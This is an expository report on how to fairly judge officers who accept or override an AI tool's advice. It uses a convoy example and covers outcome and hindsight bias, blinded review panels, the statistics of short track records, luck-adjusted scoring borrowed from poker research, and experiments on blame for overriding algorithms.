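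Knowing the result does not always change experts' ratings. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024), 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. In three, they rated it lower after a bad result than after a good result or none at all. The comparison with no result, which neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included, suggests that a bad result lowers ratings more than a good one raises them. In the remaining case, about a headache, the researchers had designed the care to be excellent, and the result made no difference. Outcome bias may not affect ratings of clearly good work, although one case is weak evidence for that.

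The evidence closest to the watch officer's situation comes from Raanan Lipshitz, the critic of Hershey and Baron's defence of judging by outcomes. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, gave officers of the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case. In two versions the decision-maker obeyed his orders, and in two he disobeyed them to take the action the situation called for. One decision of each kind succeeded and one failed. The officers considered the successful decisions better justified and the result of better decision-making, and they viewed the people who made them more favourably. Apart from the outcome, the versions differed only in whether the decision-maker obeyed.

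This finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to exclude results by telling reviewers to grade the process. The officers were judging the process, and they rated it more highly when it had led to success. The result and their expectations of the decision-maker's role together affected how they allotted reward and punishment. But disobeying a commander is more serious than overruling software, so the study is a poor guide to how much an override in itself would count against an officer.

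Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, followed this up with six versions of two military cases, again with Israeli officers as judges. As they predicted, the result changed the officers' judgements of how far the decision met normal expectations, how good the process had been, and how far the decision-maker had caused what happened. Failure had a stronger effect than success, which they had also predicted.

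The remaining hypothesis was that results would matter more where norms conflicted and less where they were clear. This held only when officers who had seen the decision and its consequences said what they themselves would do. Clear guidance on when to override a tool may therefore improve the lessons other officers draw from a case more than it improves the fairness of the grade.

### Warnings, alternatives and comparisons

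The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to disregard the result, but this has not worked well in studies. In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people to ignore the outcome removed about 15 percent of the average shift in their judgments, and even that may have been chance. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in the rest, but was larger in studies that tried to increase it. Baron and Hershey likewise concluded that understanding the confusion between a decision and its consequences is not enough to eliminate it.

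Hindsight bias may be a by-product of learning, which would partly explain why reviewers find it hard to set the result aside. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* summarises a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later learned some of the true ones. Their memories of their own estimates shifted towards the true values, even for objects whose true values they had never learned. They also got better at estimating new objects. If the same process causes both effects, reviewers can't simply switch off the bias. The finding also suggests that a reviewer who has spent the week reading about ambushes on other roads may overrate the danger a convoy faced, even without knowing what happened to it.

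Asking reviewers to think about other possible results has had some success. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less hindsight bias when they had to consider how a different result could have happened. A review panel could do this in a few minutes by describing how the convoy might have passed safely on the same information. This remedy is worth using but not relying on, since remedies as a group showed no benefit in the later meta-analysis. It also targets hindsight bias and may not reduce outcome bias.

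Results may influence a reviewer more when the reviewer compares two officers, one who ignored the report and got the convoy through and one who heeded it and delayed the convoy for nothing. *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments on a similar comparison. Participants judged a person whose fair intentions had led to a bad outcome, a person whose selfish intentions had led to a good one, or both together. Judging both together increased the influence of outcomes, although the researchers had expected it to have the opposite effect. Drawing attention to intentions before people learned the outcomes did help those who judged both together.

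These results call for caution because one of the four authors was Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Overcoming The Outcome Bias*, part of a project that documents who handled the data in her joint papers, is not a finding against this paper. Even so, a force shouldn't base a review procedure on these experiments alone.

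The order of events may matter more than the pairing. Baron and Hershey's students tended to repeat a rating once they had given it, even after the result changed. This made the bias look smaller, which was a problem for the experimenters but could help a review panel. Reviewers who commit to a grade before they hear the result will tend to keep it afterwards.

### A blinded review of the convoy

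Withholding the result is the only remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's self-control. On the night of the report, for example, the officer overrode the tool and sent the convoy by the long road. Reviewers could grade that decision without being told what happened next.

First, someone who will not grade the decision compiles a file that stops just before the officer chose. It contains the tool's recommendation as the screen showed it, whatever the officer could see of the tool's past record, every message that reached the operations room, and the time available. The compiler should copy everything from a fixed period, such as the previous twelve hours, because a compiler who knows about an ambush and picks out what seems relevant will pick out the warnings. If the officer typed an estimate or a reason at the time, it goes into a separate envelope with the choice. Anything the officer says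 later is left out for now.

Three reviewers then work alone. Each writes down how likely the tool was to be right, what they would have done, and why. They use the commander's standing guidance, under which an ambush here counts as five times as bad as a delay. They open the envelope only after writing this down, then see that the officer overrode the tool and grade the choice. They record their grades and reasons before anyone tells them what happened on the road.

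Suppose their estimates are 60, 70 and 80 percent, and a patrol later found the short road clear. The table shows their verdicts before they learn this, and what the verdicts would become if learning it raised the odds by the average amount in Fischhoff's experiments.

| Reviewer | Tool's chance of being right, judged blind | Expected loss saved by overriding | Same estimate after an average hindsight shift | Expected loss saved by overriding |
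|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 28 | 75% | 10.5 |
| B | 70% | 16 | 82% | 1.5 |
| C | 80% | 4 | 89% | −6.4 |

All three reviewers judge the override sound when they don't know the result. If they had known from the start that the road was empty, C would have called the override a mistake, B would have thought it barely defensible, and the panel would have been split.

After the reviewers submit their grades, the chair reveals the result and they may propose changes. A change needs a reason other than the result itself. If the inquiry into an ambush finds a patrol's radio warning that nobody had logged, the panel should add it to the file and grade the decision again. If C only feels that the road must have looked safer than 80 percent, the first grade stands. The panel records both the blind grade and any later one. Over some dozens of cases, the force could compare them to see how much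 knowing results affects its own reviewers, which it can't learn from studies of students.

This procedure can also grade a decision whose result nobody ever learns, because the panel has the same file as always.

A force would also have to decide whether reviewers sign their grades. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* compares doctors' reviews of insurance claims for Taiwan's national health system in 2016, when reviewers were anonymous, and 2017, when they signed their names. In a sample of 695 cases, about 15 percent of review decisions were inappropriate in both years. Anonymous reviewers were too harsh in 11.1 percent of cases and too lenient in 4.0 percent, while reviewers who signed were too harsh in 2.6 percent and too lenient in 12.8 percent. Other changes between the two years may have contributed to this difference. Signed reviews could be even more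 lenient in an officer corps where a reviewer may later serve under the person reviewed.

A language model may be able to grade a decision without knowing the result if the ending is removed from the file and the case was not in the news before the model's training ended. A fresh copy of the model also has no memory of the last case. A force considering using a model could test it the way Caplan and colleagues tested anaesthetists, by giving it hundreds of files in two versions that differ only in the ending and comparing the grades.

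### What a blinded panel can still guess

The main weakness of a blinded review is that holding one may reveal the result. If a force convenes panels only after disasters, every reviewer knows before opening the file that the decision ended badly.

Mixing in other cases helps, but how much depends on how the force selects them. The officer who always accepts the tool's advice loses 75 convoys in 1,000 nights. If the panel receives those 75 files and 75 chosen at random from the nights that ended well, a reviewer can infer that the chance of an ambush is one in two, far above the true rate of 7.5 percent. If the panel instead receives every night on which there was a report of suspicious activity, 30 percent of the files will involve an ambush. A careful reviewer would estimate the same 30 percent from the file itself, so when the force selects cases by something visible in the file, the reviewer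 learns nothing more about the outcome from the fact that a case was selected.

Blinding also stops the panel from treating an ambush as a clue to something the log left out. Revealing the result afterwards gives the panel a chance to look for the missing evidence. If the panel finds none, it must choose between a blind grade based on an incomplete file and a revised grade based on suspicion. Suspicion might be enough for a decision about retraining, but it would be a weak basis for ending a career.

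The evidence for the procedure as a whole is indirect. People who don't know a result can't be biased by it, and the emergency physicians rated care higher without a result than after a bad one. Both points support withholding the result, but a force would have to try the procedure to learn whether officers would stand by a blind grade after hearing that six soldiers had died, particularly if their own commander wanted someone held responsible for the deaths.

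Some cases, such as the strike on the school in Minab, are too well known for any reviewer to grade without knowing the result. A force could still have a panel grade other decisions from the same weeks, without telling it the results, in which officers had received similar recommendations from the same system with similar warnings. If the panel found most of those decisions acceptable, the force would need some reason other than the deaths to call the well-known one inexcusable.

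## How much can a few results show about a decision-maker?

A blinded panel can grade single decisions fairly, but commanders also want to know which officers generally judge a tool's advice well, and they usually look at a record of results to find out. Luck affects each result so much that even an unbiased reviewer learns little from a short record. The informativeness principle is a reason to use results, but it does not specify how many are needed to support a verdict.

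### Two officers and ten decisions

Suppose one watch officer correctly accepts or overrides a tool's advice 70 percent of the time, and another does so 60 percent of the time. Assume for now that wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding do equal harm, that both officers face equally difficult decisions each night, and that one night's result doesn't affect the next.

A commander who has just met one of them, and doesn't know which, should put the chance that this is the better officer at 50 percent. Then the officer makes a bad call. The better officer does so 30 percent of the time and the weaker one 40 percent, so the chance falls to:

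0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 0.43

A good call would have raised the chance to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60), or 54 percent. Seven good calls out of ten would raise it only to 55 percent, and even ten out of ten would raise it only to 82 percent.

Comparing the two officers is no easier. Over ten decisions each, the better officer scores higher just under 60 percent of the time, they tie about 17 percent of the time, and the weaker officer scores higher about 24 percent of the time.

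Researchers usually want a test with only a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two equally good officers (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). To work out how many decisions it would take to tell the two officers apart this reliably, let n be the number of decisions each officer makes.

- If both officers were equally good, at the average rate of 65 percent, the gap between their scores would vary by luck with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / n), or 0.675/√n.
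- To keep false alarms to 5 percent, the reviewer reports a difference only when the gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations, which is 1.322/√n.
- With the real rates of 70 and 60 percent, the standard deviation is √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n), or 0.671/√n. For the gap to clear the bar four times in five, the true gap of 0.10 must be 0.84 of these standard deviations above it, a further 0.565/√n.

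Solving 0.10 = 1.887/√n gives n of about 356. An officer who faces one contested recommendation a week would need nearly seven years to make that many decisions.

Larger differences take fewer decisions to detect. By the same method, 42 decisions each would be enough to distinguish an officer who is right 70 percent of the time from one who is right 40 percent of the time. A force can also pool its officers' results. Twenty officers trained on one course, with 18 decisions each, make 360 decisions in total, roughly enough to compare that course with another.

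A commander can reasonably fill a post on weaker evidence than a scientist would require, because someone has to run the operations room and a weak clue is better than none. If the commander picks whichever officer scored higher over ten decisions, and tosses a coin after a tie, the choice will be right about 68 percent of the time. That is a reasonable basis for choosing between two candidates for one post, but a poor one for ending a career, because the choice would be wrong about one time in three.

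### When one error does more harm than the other

In the convoy case, an ambush is five times as bad as a delay, so the share of right calls is a misleading score. On a night with a report, overriding is the sound choice under the override rule, even though it will usually look wrong afterwards.

In the earlier comparison of five officers, where half the nights brought a report, the officer who always made the sound choice was right 62.5 percent of the time, while the one who always accepted was right 82.5 percent of the time but did nearly twice the harm. Collecting more results would strengthen the wrong conclusion, because after about 78 nights each, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of showing the more harmful officer to be significantly better. Scores also depend on which nights an officer is assigned. If only one night in five brought a report, the sound officer would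 score 82 percent without deciding any differently.

A better score gives the two kinds of error different weights. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a statistical framework for comparing people, AI systems and the two together. Its score multiplies the rate of one kind of error by a weight and adds the rate of the other, so lower is better. If an ambush counts as 1 and a needless delay as 0.2 in the convoy example, the officer who always accepts scores 0.175 and the sound officer scores 0.095.

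Weighting puts the officers in the right order, but luck still makes them hard to tell apart. By a rough calculation like the one above, a reviewer would need about 214 nights from each to distinguish these two reliably by the harm done. Counting ambushes alone is even less informative. The diligent officer from the earlier example loses convoys on 4.5 percent of nights and the careless one on 7.5 percent, and telling them apart by ambushes would take nearly 1,000 nights each. A single ambush lowers the probability that an officer is the diligent one from 50 to 37.5 percent.

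### The road nobody took

These calculations assume that every decision produces a result. But after an override, usually nobody learns whether the short road was safe. The record is missing those results, and waiting longer does not supply them.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies how this gap affects a supervisor's opinion of a machine. Its example is a doctor who decides, with a machine's help, whether to do a biopsy. In each case, doing the biopsy is either right or wrong. The doctor and the machine each form a judgement, and each has its own error rates. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who doesn't know which but has a belief about it. A doctor who was sure the machine was better would follow it whenever they disagreed, and one who was sure it was worse would ignore it. The doctor learns whether the machine was correct only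 by doing the biopsy.

The learning rule is Bayes' rule with a gap in it. After a case in which the supervisor acts:

new odds that the machine is better = old odds × (chance that a better machine would have given this advice) / (chance that a worse one would have)

Both chances are conditional on what the case turned out to be. The odds stay the same after a case in which the supervisor does not act.

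In the convoy example, "acting" means using the short road. Suppose the road is safe on 90 percent of nights. A good tool approves it on 90 percent of safe nights and warns against it on 70 percent of dangerous ones. A poor tool approves it on 80 percent of safe nights and warns against it on 40 percent of dangerous ones. The officer's own judgement is right on 85 percent of safe nights and 60 percent of dangerous ones.

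| Tool's advice | The road was | Chance with a good tool | Chance with a poor tool | Odds that the tool is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | Safe | 90% | 80% | × 1.125 |
| Use it | Dangerous | 30% | 60% | × 0.5 |
| Avoid it | Safe | 10% | 20% | × 0.5 |
| Avoid it | Dangerous | 70% | 40% | × 1.75 |

An officer who always follows the tool sees only the results in the top two rows. When the poor tool approves a road, the road is safe 12 times for every time it is dangerous. Twelve safe arrivals and one ambush roughly double the odds that the tool is good. The officer grows steadily more confident in a poor tool because its worst fault is false alarms, and nobody drives the roads it wrongly rejects to find out that they are safe.

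An officer who overrides some of the advice would do better, but not always well enough. Given the convoy's stakes, this officer should follow the tool completely once the chance that it is good passes about 70 percent, and rely on personal judgement when that chance is below about 53 percent. In between, the officer should use the short road only when both the tool and personal judgement approve it. Starting from an even chance, eight safe arrivals on roads that both approved are enough to pass 70 percent. Even if the tool is poor, there is about a 46 percent chance that the first eight convoys on the short road all have both approvals and arrive safely. After that, the officer stops testing the tool's warnings. An ambush may revive the officer's doubts, but the officer's confidence may also keep rising permanently.

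De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this is a general danger. A supervisor who always acts on personal judgement, and merely observes the machine's advice, eventually learns whether the machine is better. One who overrides it depending on current belief may not:

- If the machine is worse, and the cases in which acting is right are common enough, the supervisor's belief settles but may settle on the wrong answer. With the convoy figures, "common enough" means that the road is safe on more than about 82 percent of nights.
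- If the machine is better, and such cases are rare enough, the belief never settles. The supervisor goes on trusting and doubting the machine forever.

Biopsy decisions can leave a doctor doubting a machine's advice indefinitely. Suppose one patient in ten has cancer, a better machine flags 90 percent of cancers and 10 percent of healthy patients, and a worse one flags 80 and 20 percent. Out of 1,000 patients, the better machine flags 90 with cancer and 90 without. Each confirmed cancer multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 1.125, and each needless biopsy halves them, so a doctor who follows the better machine soon loses trust in it. The doctor then relies on personal judgement and sometimes biopsies patients the machine had cleared. Many of them turn out to be healthy, which restores the doctor's trust, and the cycle repeats.

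These results depend on a failing that *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias, in which the supervisor learns nothing from untested cases. Even an untested case provides some evidence, because a poor tool will disagree with a competent officer more often than a good tool will. An appendix shows that a supervisor who gives these disagreements their full weight eventually reaches the right answer, as does one who sees the truth in every case. Partial weight also works if it is large enough. Weighing disagreements this way is hard for a tired officer, and it requires reliable error rates for the officer and for both good and poor tools.

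De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider supervisors who distrust the machine and give its errors too much weight. Enough extra weight keeps them from trusting a worse machine, but it can also convince them that a better one is worse. A commander who sees an officer constantly overriding a tool should be slow to conclude that the officer is stubborn. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that such habits need not come from distrust of machines, because the officer may lack the feedback to learn better.

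The model describes what happens after an unlimited number of cases, with a machine that never changes. Real tools receive updates and enemies learn to fool them, so an officer's opinion of a tool may be out of date before it settles. A force can help that opinion settle sooner by testing some rejected advice, with the opposing commander's help after an exercise or with a drone or patrol in an operation. Where such tests are impossible, a force can use the statistical framework's cautious default, which keeps the person's own decision unless following the AI would lower the weighted loss even in the worst case.

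### Lucky successes and early failures

Recorded results can also mislead the people who produced them. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not, such as a convoy that gets through after the officer ignored a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one and quite differently from the one whose mission failed. Reviewers without special training would probably also grade a lucky acceptance of AI advice as a success.

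In a further set of experiments, everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph describing a near miss. That group then chose riskier options. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily having lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Written estimates may therefore miss such a change, because an officer could keep logging 30 percent while becoming more willing to run the risk.

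A safe arrival is some evidence that a road is less dangerous than it seemed, so it would be reasonable to lower the risk estimate slightly. If the officer's 30 percent estimate rests on the equivalent of ten similar nights, three of them with an ambush, one more safe night should lower it to 3 in 11, or 27 percent. Overriding is still sound at that level of risk. Yet an officer who ignored every report would have about a one in six chance of arriving safely five times in a row (0.7⁵), which could easily feel like skill.

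Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). A facilitator could therefore ask the opposing commander how close the ambush came to succeeding before the unit records that night's convoy as a success.

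Early bad luck pushes people the other way. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that people keep choosing options they rate highly and avoid those they rate poorly, so they discover when they have overrated an option but not when they have underrated one.

Suppose 100 officers try a new tool that is right 80 percent of the time, and each abandons it if its first recommendation fails. Twenty officers stop after one failure. The other 80 continue until their records settle near 80 percent. The average across all 100 officers' records is about 64 percent, and the 20 who gave up cannot find out that they were unlucky. Denrell extends the argument to people who use an option less after a bad experience but don't abandon it. An officer who consults the tool one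 night in ten will correct a bad first impression much more slowly than one who uses it every night.

Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to explaining caution by people's characters. A reviewer may think an officer who never accepts a tool's advice is timid, when the habit began after the tool failed once in the first week. An officer who trusts the tool too much, by contrast, keeps getting results that could correct the mistake. But the officer may learn of the mistake by being ambushed, or may never learn of it if the tool's main fault is false alarms that nobody tests. A force can make this learning safer by requiring officers to use a new tool for a fixed number of exercises before they decide whether it is any good.

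### Running the same night again

An exercise can also produce many results from one decision. Controllers save the situation at the moment the recommendation appeared, then play out each choice many times and compare the spread of losses. Kim and Sandholm (2026) give the standard formula in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The average result of T independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the true average, and its variance is that of a single run divided by T.

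On the night of the report, the short road has a 30 percent chance of a loss of 100, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 46. The long road has a 70 percent chance of a loss of 20, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the controllers run each choice once, the short road looks better about half the time (0.7 × 0.7), the long road looks better three times in ten, and otherwise they tie. If they run each 100 times, the average loss will typically be within about 5 of 30 for the short road and within about 1 of 14 for the long road, so the long road, which is the better choice, will almost always look better.

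Reruns are most useful when the danger depends on the interaction of many factors, such as the timing of patrols, the speed of the trucks and the distance to help, and nobody could have worked it out directly. Their accuracy still depends on how realistically the software simulates the enemy. If a controller simply tells the software that the enemy ambushes the road 30 percent of the time, 100 runs will just return that guess with some noise.

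Reviewers can also rerun a saved night with, say, thirty officers who haven't heard how it ended, showing each the same screen and messages. If 26 of them override the tool, reviewers have some evidence of what a peer would have done, which they need for the substitution test. Rerunning the night with the same officers is less useful because they remember the scenario. Controllers should also ask the tool for its recommendation several times, because software built on a language model may give different answers to the same input.

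### Taking the luck out of a score

Poker researchers faced the same shortage of data. In 2015 four professional players played 80,000 hands against the computer program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. The result was still only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). The paper's method, the action-informed value assessment tool, adjusts each result for luck.

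The simplest adjustment corrects for the luck of the cards. It compares the value of a player's position after a card is dealt with the average value over all the cards that could have come. It then subtracts any gain from the player's final result and adds back any loss. These corrections average out to zero, so they don't change the player's expected score.

The same correction works in a convoy exercise if the opposing force decides by drawing lots. Suppose it ambushes the short road on 3 nights in 10, an ambush counts as a loss of 100, and a safe trip counts as 0. If the officer sends the convoy that way, the expected loss is 30. The adjusted loss is 100 + (30 − 100) = 30 if there is an ambush and 0 + (30 − 0) = 30 if there is none. Either way, the officer's score equals the expected loss, which determines whether the decision was sound.

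The values used in the correction can be wrong without biasing the score. If the controllers had valued an ambush at 80 instead of 100, the expected loss before the draw would be 24. The adjusted loss would be 44 after an ambush and 24 after a safe arrival, which still averages 30 over many nights (0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 24). Wrong probabilities would bias the score, because controllers who put the chance of an ambush at 10 percent would score the officer at 10 every night instead of 30.

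AIVAT makes two more adjustments when the researchers know a player's strategy. Good poker players vary their choices at random, and the method corrects for the luck in those choices as it does for the cards. It also averages the result over all the hidden cards the player might have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation of a single hand from 26.0 to 21.3 chips. The full method reduced it to 8.1, a cut of 68 percent, so researchers need about a tenth as many hands to reach the same conclusion. The reduction depends on how accurate the estimated values are. In a small practice game with almost perfect estimates, the method removed more than 99 percent of the standard deviation. Against an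 opponent who played very differently from what the estimates assumed, it removed 48 to 75 percent. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method was even more effective in DeepStack, another poker program.

Adjusting for luck can reverse the apparent result. Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After the AIVAT adjustment, it had won an average of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

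The method would help less in assessing a watch officer than it did with Pluribus, because nobody can write down the exact probability that a person will override a tool. That leaves only the adjustment for chance events, which cut the number of hands needed in the Texas hold'em test by about a third. The same cut would reduce the 356 decisions calculated earlier to about 240. The reduction could be much larger in an exercise where almost everything after the officer's choice is decided by drawing lots. In a real operation, the enemy's actions aren't decided by lot, and nobody knows the probabilities that the method needs.

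The estimated values also have to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm showed this by choosing the values afterwards, using the hands that Pluribus and 13 professionals had played. One set of values made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Other sets made each player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. A review board that hears about the ambush before it estimates how dangerous the position was has similar freedom, and hindsight bias would influence its estimate.

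Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands for which their estimated values were uncertain. This cut the number of hands needed by 43 percent compared with weighting every hand equally. But their equally weighted version, trained on little data, was noisier than the unadjusted results, and the reduction compared with those was about 27 percent. An exercise that adjusts its scores using poor estimates can therefore produce worse scores than simply counting the losses.

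### What an exercise has to record

Both methods depend on information that units seldom write down, and controllers can't reconstruct most of it later without knowing how the exercise ended.

| What to record | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the officer's screen, every message received, and the time available | At the decision | Reruns |
| The tool's version, settings and input data | At the decision | Reruns |
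| The officer's choice, reason and estimate of the tool's chance of being right | Before the result | Reruns and luck adjustment |
| The plans open to the opposing force and the chance of each | Before the exercise | Reruns and luck adjustment |
| The loss assigned to an ambush, a delay and the positions in between | Before the exercise | Luck adjustment and weighted scores |
| Each random draw and how it came out | As it happens | Luck adjustment |
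| Whether the rejected road was safe | After the exercise | Learning how good the tool is |

Assigning probabilities to the opposing force's plans will be the hardest part, because a good opposing commander wants to react to what the convoy does, and those reactions have no known probability. One compromise is to draw lots for the decisions that most affect the score, such as which road to watch, and let the commander fight the rest of the battle freely. The score will still contain some luck, but nobody has to invent a probability for the commander's changes of mind.

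## Is overriding a machine blamed more than following it?

Luck makes a short record of results unreliable, though it largely cancels out over enough cases. But if graders mark down an officer who overrode the tool more harshly than one who followed it to an equally bad result, collecting more cases won't correct that bias.

Legal scholars have predicted that overriding a machine will be blamed more than following it. Harry Surden, whom Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) quote in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high computer-generated risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored. A judge who follows the score can cite it as a justification, so following it is safer. Judges may already reason this way. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic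 Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 40 percent in marginal cases, and one explanation is that judges expect some of the blame to fall on the recommendation.

The tool is right seven times in ten, so counting errors favours accepting its advice on the night of the report, even if graders have no feelings about machines. The experiments on blame test for an additional penalty for going against the advice itself.

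### Bonuses in the laboratory

The most direct evidence of a penalty for overriding a machine comes from a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Hossein Nikpayam and Francis de Véricourt. According to theHRDIRECTOR's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, a model produced a recommendation, a decision-maker either followed it or used their own judgement, and a manager then paid the decision-maker a bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some only one and some none. Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the recommendation, even when doing so was justified and led to a better outcome.

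Punishing a correct override goes beyond outcome grading, which would count it as a success. But the published account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the cut in bonuses. It also doesn't break the results down by what managers could see, which matters because a manager who saw no recommendations presumably couldn't tell who had departed from one. Other coverage, such as Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), closely follows the press release, ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, so it isn't independent confirmation. A blog post about what appears to be the same study, *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override when the decision ended badly.

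The post also quotes the researchers' advice that managers need better tools to evaluate the reasons for a departure, especially when those reasons rest on tacit knowledge. That suggests the managers could not see the reasons, in which case some of the penalty may have been reasonable. In the convoy example, a report of suspicious activity arrives on one night in ten. A commander who doesn't know whether one came in would put the danger at 7.5 percent. At that figure, the expected loss is 18.5 for overriding and 7.5 for accepting, so even a sound override would look like a mistake to that commander.

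But the override is itself evidence that there was a report. Suppose half the officers override only when there is a report, while the other half override on a whim on one night in ten. There was then a report on 55 percent of the nights with an override (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1). The chance of danger given an override is nearly 19 percent, just above the 17 percent at which overriding becomes sound. A commander who thinks that more than about 41 percent of overrides come from careful officers should give this officer the benefit of the doubt.

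*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) builds an economic model on a similar inference. In the model, low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. An override can therefore make a worker look skilled. The model shows what could happen if graders drew this inference, but Kremer's managers reportedly did the opposite.

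### Paying to punish people who ignored advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, measured punishment with real money. Sixty people chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to keep the points or share them. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the possible choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 punishing each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. A hundred points were worth £4. The researchers randomly selected a tenth of the evaluators and carried out one of the ten punishment choices each had made.

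Evaluators learned what the advice recommended, who or what wrote it, and what the person chose. They did not see the text of the advice or the person's reasons. Each choice fixed the payout, so luck played no part. The average number of points they spent on punishment was as follows.

| What the person did | After no advice | After advice to keep the points | After advice to share them |
|---|---|---|---|
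| Kept all the points | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Shared them | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Selfish choices drew about 41 percent more punishment when they went against the advice than when they followed it. People who shared despite selfish advice lost half a point more than people who shared as advised. That is the closest published figure for a penalty on an override that most people would call the better choice, and it is much smaller than the average difference of 3.3 points between punishment for keeping and for sharing.

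Evaluators punished people equally whether the advice came from GPT-4 or from a person. The penalty therefore seems to be for ignoring advice in general, and a watch officer who overruled a human intelligence analyst might face it too. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's, but did not punish them any differently.

A penalty of this size would matter mainly in close cases. Suppose a commander marked a needless delay 41 percent more harshly because the officer had ignored the tool, counting it as a loss of about 28 instead of 20. The officer would then expect a better grade from accepting the tool's advice whenever its chance of being right was above 78 percent, even though overriding is sound up to 83 percent. On the night of the report, that chance was 70 percent, so overriding would still earn the better grade on average.

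The experiment may also exaggerate the penalty. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and choice, whereas most reviewers see one officer and one case. Evaluators also answered questions about the advice before deciding each punishment. Seeing the advice change while the choice stayed the same may have prompted them to react to it.

### Jurors and doctors

Medical negligence is closer to the watch officer's position, because a reasonable treatment can still end in harm. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had chosen a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting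 the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the doctor gained no similar advantage by rejecting it and giving the standard one.

The first result is hard to interpret because a doctor who rejected the standard dose had departed from both the machine's advice and normal practice. The second is more worrying for the watch officer because it suggests that overriding the machine to make the conventional choice may earn little credit once something has gone wrong.

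In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had contradicted an AI that flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. But radiologists whose AI had also missed it did not fare clearly better with jurors than those who had worked without AI.

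Some of that extra blame may be justified. When software finds a bleed in a scan, jurors learn that the bleed was detectable, which makes it more likely that the radiologist was careless. This inference is weaker if the software often raises false alarms, and jurors who learned the AI's error rates tended to be easier on the radiologist. A commander reviewing an ignored warning would similarly need to know how many of the tool's earlier warnings had been false.

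### The judge and the drunk driver

Ozer and colleagues tested the prediction about judges in experiments whose hypotheses they had registered in advance. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation and the judge had agreed, or had recommended prison and the judge had disagreed. All participants rated how much the judge was to blame.

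The first study combined two representative samples of Americans, 2,765 people in total. On a scale converted to 0–100, participants blamed a judge who had agreed with the algorithm about 9 points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had overridden it about 6 points more. The difference between agreeing and overriding was not statistically significant, and the effect of advice did not differ between the algorithm and the probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge.

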